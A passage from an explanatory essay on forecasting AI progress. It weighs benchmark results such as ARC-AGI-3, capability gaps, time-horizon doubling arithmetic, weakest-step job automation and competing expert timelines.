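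*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an independent system, an agent that cleared 143 of 183 public levels in one run. On the levels it cleared, it typically used 23% fewer actions than the human baseline. Across all the levels, it matched or beat the baseline on about half, needed more actions than people on about a quarter, and failed the other 40. An average over all the levels would hide these differences and make the agent look somewhat worse than people at everything.

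### The same weakness each time?

In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% and Gemini 3 Deep Think 84.6% on version 2. The closely related GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.2% and 0.4% on version 3 when it came out. This suggests that versions 1, 2 and 3 did not all expose the same weakness, because a model that overcame it on version 2 should have done reasonably well on version 3.

Two explanations fit this. Perhaps training on puzzles raised the scores on version 2 without making models much better at learning new rules, so the old weakness remained. Or perhaps version 3 requires other skills, such as exploring without instructions and remembering what happened many turns ago. The large effect of memory settings favours the second explanation, but the first probably contributes too, since there is evidence that models were trained on the puzzles.

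The models' reasoning also supports this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two models that scored under 0.5%. In one common failure, a model understood what an action did but misunderstood how the whole game worked. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the solver all the evidence at once, so this mistake has less chance to build up.

Researchers disagree about whether poor perception is also to blame. The foundation says it isn't a limiting factor, because existing models won some games using the same grids of numbers once they had the right software. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* states in its full title that perception, not planning, governs results on version 3. Both could be right about different games, since a model may read one game's grid correctly but fail to notice in another that a group of coloured squares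 is meant to be a single object.

### Other gaps

The evidence on simple visual questions is less encouraging for AI than the ARC-AGI results. Most of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' 2026 exam came from errors in visual perception, and the models in *LEVANTE-bench* scored only slightly above chance on mental rotation, which children can do. Each study measured performance only once, so neither can show how fast the gap is closing.

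People don't always get such questions right either. *VISTA* (2026) reports results from Baby Vision, a set of very simple visual puzzles that 16 adults with university degrees completed. They got 95.0% of the mazes right, but only 89.5% of the questions that involved following a line to see what it connects. A model that misses one line in ten is therefore no worse than people at this task.

In July 2025, METR estimated that AI agents' ability to operate a computer by sight was about two years behind their programming ability. If that estimate holds, agents should be about as good at using a screen in mid-2027 as they were at programming in mid-2025. The 2025 result is too old to establish how large the gap is now.

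Some famous weaknesses have gone away. When Sana Labs interviewed Ethan Mollick in 2026, the interviewer pointed out that models were winning gold medals at mathematics olympiads well before OpenAI could announce that ChatGPT correctly counts the three Rs in "strawberry". Mollick replied that what AI is unexpectedly bad at changes over time.

Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) reports that the remaining gaps in Anthropic's newest public model concern taste and judgement, and are harder to describe than simple errors. One expert's trial can't establish how large or common those gaps are, but it is consistent with METR's finding that models still do worse than people on some tasks that need judgement.

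If Mollick is right, the gaps will also become harder to track. Anyone can check whether a model has counted the coffee mugs correctly, and a later model can take the same test. Taste, like philosophy, can't be checked against a list of correct answers. Good judgement isn't obviously easy for people either. Many people have poor taste in prose and pick the wrong research projects, so a model that does the same may be failing the way people do.

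### Delay or a lasting difference

The unevenness in this record may be mostly delay, with AI reaching some human abilities later than others. If so, gaps should generally close as models improve, even those nobody trained for. Alternatively, AI's pattern of limits may differ from the human one in a lasting way. Then each gap will close only after targeted training, and models that passed the old tests will still fail new ones that people find equally easy.

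Both readings predict that scores on a well-known test will rise, so to tell them apart we need to see how a model does on a new test before its developers can prepare for it. Even that result can be unfair to AI, because the foundation designs each version to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and people. A determined designer can probably build such a test as long as AI has any weakness left.

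A better method would be to have people invent many easy tasks without first trying them on a model, then count how many the newest models fail. If one generation of models failed 20 of every 100 new tasks, and the next failed 5 of every 100 equally easy new tasks, that would be strong evidence of delay, even if designers could still fill an entire benchmark with the failures.

Up to March 2026, the ARC-AGI results suggested a lasting difference between AI's limits and people's. Models that had nearly solved one version at first scored close to zero on the next, and at least some of their earlier progress came from practising on the puzzles. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, arguing that AI reasoning is reliable only where a model already has enough knowledge of the field and the answers can be checked, whereas people can reason about things they know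 little about.

The results since then are better evidence that the gap is a delay rather than a lasting difference. A general model went from failing nearly every game to finishing almost all of them, on private games that differ from the public ones, and did better than systems built for the contest. The foundation calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, though it doesn't consider Astra an AGI. But OpenAI had known about the games for over a year, so this kind of test wasn't new to Astra. The visual failures also remain a possible example of a lasting difference until someone repeats those tests on the newest models.

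The next chance to apply the rule will be ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will require solvers to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. A low AI score at launch would be evidence of a lasting difference only if ordinary people do well on the same tasks. Most people don't find it easy to invent things. If they also do badly, the result would fit the common-scale picture just as well.

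## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Two people can agree on every current AI score and still disagree by decades about when AI will take over most work, because a forecast also needs assumptions about how fast AI will improve at each kind of task. The three pictures lead to different assumptions.

Suppose AI is better than any mathematician at proving theorems, about as good as a professional at programming, and worse than most researchers at designing experiments. On the shared-ceiling picture, theorem proving is an exception, and AI will stop improving at programming and experimental design near the level of the best people. On the common-scale picture, designing experiments must be harder for people than proving theorems or programming, and AI will eventually surpass people at it too. On the different-pattern picture, AI's record on theorems and programs is a poor guide to when, or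 whether, it will design good experiments.

### From a gap to a delay

Time horizons let us quantify this disagreement. If one field's horizon is 50 times shorter than another's, as METR's 2025 figures suggested for computer use, it is 5.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate in Kinniment and colleagues' update, the weaker field will reach the stronger one's present level in about 20 months (5.6 × 3.6).

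Other growth rates give very different answers:

| Doubling time, stronger field | Doubling time, weaker field | Gap after a year | Time for the weaker field to reach the stronger field's present level | Picture this fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 50 times | 20 months | Common-scale |
| 4 months | 20 months | About 260 times | Over 9 years | Different-pattern |
| 4 months | No more progress | 400 times | Never | Different-pattern |
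| No more progress | 3.6 months | 5 times | 20 months | Shared-ceiling |

If the stronger field's horizon doubles every 4 months and the weaker one's every 20 months, the first grows eightfold in a year and the second by about half, so the ratio between them grows about fivefold each year. METR estimated in 2025 that the doubling time for self-driving was 20 months.

All four cases start from the same two scores, so a forecaster can't tell which case is right from a single comparison between fields. The forecaster needs at least two measurements of each field, some time apart. Errors in the horizons matter less. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true gap were 115 or 22 instead of 50, a delay of 20 months would become 25 or 16 months.

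Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work is five doublings, so closing it would take 18 months at METR's rate. It would take about eight years at the slow growth that OpenAI's published success rates imply for the 80% horizon, and about two years at the growth they imply for the 50% horizon.

A forecast also needs a defined endpoint. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, he shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

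Those two numbers change the forecast a lot. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon would take 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the slower rate, while reaching a one-year horizon would take 11 doublings, or 44 months at the faster rate. (The group's own dates are earlier because its model allows for AI speeding up AI research.) There isn't much evidence that either horizon is the right one to use, though. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a huge weakness of the method is that nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is.

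### The weakest step in a job

Even a correct forecast for each task doesn't give a date for automating a job, because most jobs combine many tasks that all have to go right. Suppose an AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of a job's ten tasks, but only 30% of the time at the tenth. If nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes the job about 27% of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.30). If it succeeded 99% of the time at all ten, it would complete the job about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

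The first AI looks almost ready because its average success rate per step is 92%. But making its nine good steps perfect would raise its overall success rate to only 30%, while doubling its success rate on the weak step would raise it to 55%. Jaggedness therefore matters a lot for forecasts of automation. A forecaster can find the weak step by asking which part of the job people find hardest if the common-scale picture is right, but on the different-pattern picture the weak step may be one that nobody thought to list.

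Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that automating one step helps more when AI can also do the steps next to it, because a company can then hand over the whole stretch. The gains then come in jumps, when AI becomes reliable enough for longer stretches. If that's right, a job could change very little while AI improves at most of its steps, then change a lot after one more improvement.

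There are three good replies to the weakest-step argument, though none of them removes the problem.

A person can do the weak step instead of the AI. If they succeed at it 99% of the time, the job's success rate returns to 90%, and the company may need far fewer people. How many fewer depends on how long the weak step takes. If it takes a tenth of the working time, each person can do at most ten times as much work; if it takes half, at most twice as much.

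*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes jobs of this kind, in which AI does most of the tasks and people handle exceptions, check results or supervise. It also describes companies that undo or redesign automation when quality falls too far. People also have to know which step is weak, and the consultants who trusted GPT-4's analysis of the brand strategy case did not know.

Companies can also reorganise the work so that it no longer needs the weak step, or needs it less often. Epoch AI used email to show why this is hard. Models could already write a good email in 2025, but they didn't know whether the user wanted a job someone was offering, or what the user had said to a colleague over lunch. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations would mean new equipment, privacy problems and a change in what people accept at work. So reorganisation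 can get around a weakness, but only as fast as institutions can change. Partly for this sort of reason, Narayanan (2026) argued in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects jobs to change radically.

The reply that would matter most for forecasts is that AI could fix its own weaknesses by doing AI research. There is now some evidence that AI speeds up this research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

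The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The bigger problem for the weakest-step argument is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Even if AI helps companies improve models twice as fast at what the models already do well, it might help much less with the step that succeeds 30% of the time.

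### Cotra on software

Forecasters disagree mostly about how far success on verifiable tasks will carry over to other work. Ajeya Cotra's forecast depends least on this carryover, because it is almost entirely about software.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but since progress might have sped up, she chose 24 as her median and gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after the previous record holder.

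Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that take people over eight hours. By March, she expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November result of about a working week is between her two forecasts if a week means 40 hours.

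Even within software, Cotra doesn't assume that success on one kind of task carries over completely to another. She thought AI already had a horizon of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, but not on METR's less precisely specified tasks. She also asks whether an 80-hour horizon would be enough for projects of any size, since a month-long software project is often just a collection of shorter tasks, which some AIs could divide up and others could do. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't understand the whole might itself take two months, or over 300 hours of work, which is well beyond an 80-hour horizon.

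Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) separates the two kinds of work even more sharply. The author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and don't need many new ideas. But the author put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. That estimate would have to be much higher if the author expected success on checkable tasks to carry over easily to research.

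Underestimates like Cotra's have been common. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. The underestimates are a good reason to move forecasts of measurable progress earlier, but a weaker reason to do so for judgement or taste, because people can only score a forecast if someone has measured the result.

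### Patel on AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his mind more than most. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) couldn't see why people who expected human-like AI soon were also enthusiastic about training models on verifiable outcomes. He reasoned that if AI were about to learn the way people do, companies wouldn't need to build in one skill after another. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

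In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mainly because AI went so quickly from failing at school competitions to solving famous open problems in mathematics.

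He accepts Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Mathematicians also want understanding, while AI companies mainly care whether a new method works, so persistence and a knack for combining known ideas from different fields should get AI further in AI research than in mathematics. One of his examples is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. A researcher he knows argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already found its central idea.

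In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects success in mathematics to carry over to other work only indirectly. He says current AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos. On his account, AI becomes very good at AI research, where progress is easy to measure, and finds better ways for models to learn. Those methods then make AI better at everything else, as the transformer did after researchers designed it for translation.

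Cindy Wu, a critic Patel quotes, replies that most of the work is in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel thinks good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he did with a Princeton student, which found that better data explains more of the pretraining progress since 2019 than better model designs do. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and artificially generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without being experts in anything else. But the study was about pretraining, so it doesn't establish that the same researchers could build good training tasks for law or management.

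There are two other reasons to doubt his dates. First, he imagines automated research making the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in a single year. That progress took about six years, so research would have to speed up about sixfold, whereas METR's uncertain estimate is twofold. Second, the tests on which METR found AI weakest included designing evaluations, which is part of AI research. The gap between checkable work and judgement therefore exists within the field that is supposed to close it. AI might not need good judgement if it can run enough experiments, just as it didn't seem to need deep questions to solve the Millennium Prize problem. But a large training run can be far more expensive than checking a failed proof.

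The AI Futures Project goes further than Patel. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that it will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic influenced them more than any other source. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on progress at well-defined tasks carrying over, through AI research, to the rest of office work.

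### Erdil on the feedback loop

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this route will work so quickly. He and Kokotajlo discussed it with Patel (2026) in November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself fast enough to make ten years of progress in about six months, with computing power and data roughly fixed. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up.

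Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at both tasks is easy to check. He expects full automation to take more than a decade longer, which implies that success on such tasks carries over slowly to other work, or that the rest of human work contains much harder problems.

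Chess provides a precedent for that view. Epoch AI mentions Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that, if people had measured time horizons with chess, they would have concluded in the early 1990s that AI could do tasks that take people hours or days. That would have been roughly right about chess and useless for predicting anything else. Today's models are much more general than a chess program, so the comparison probably understates how much progress in one field carries over to others. But the example shows that a trend can be real in one field without being a trend in AI's abilities as a whole.

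The forecasts are also hard to compare by their dates alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that people use "timelines" for the time until AI has certain abilities, until it changes the physical world, or until people no longer have a real part in AI research, among other things. Patel's 2030 forecast is about what AI will be able to do, while full automation in Erdil's sense could also require companies to build and deploy robots. This difference may explain some of the ten years between them. The rest seems to come mainly from how much each expects AI research to speed itself up.

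### Questions to ask about a new result

Each new result will seem to support somebody's forecast. Five questions help to decide whether a result should change a forecast. Suppose that in 2027, a company announces that its AI can beat any game on Steam, as Erdil expects.

| Question | For the Steam result |
|---|---|
| Which human group is the comparison? | Most buyers never finish some games, so "better than the average player" could mean very little. A fair comparison would be with people who tried seriously, or with the best players. |
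| Which items are in the test, and who chose them? | The company should fix the list before trying the AI. Leaving out every game that needs fast reactions or a sense of humour would hide the likeliest gaps. |
| Can the test register superhuman scores? | Finishing a game is pass or fail. Finishing times, or matches against strong opponents, would reveal whether AI stops near the best human level. |
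| Did the developer train for the task? | Games that came out after training ended would be a better test than famous ones with thousands of walkthroughs online. New games are also what it takes to tell a delay from a lasting difference. |
| Which picture would have predicted something else? | It depends on the order in which AI learned the games, and on what it still gets wrong. |

The last question is the easiest to forget. All three pictures allow AI to get better at games, so the announcement by itself would be little evidence for any of them. If AI had mastered the games in roughly the order of their difficulty for people, that would count against the different-pattern picture. If the last games it mastered were ones that six-year-olds enjoy, that would count against the common-scale picture. And if AI's finishing times settled close to the human records in many games, with no technical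 reason why they couldn't be shorter, people who rejected the shared-ceiling picture after chess and Go would have to reconsider it.
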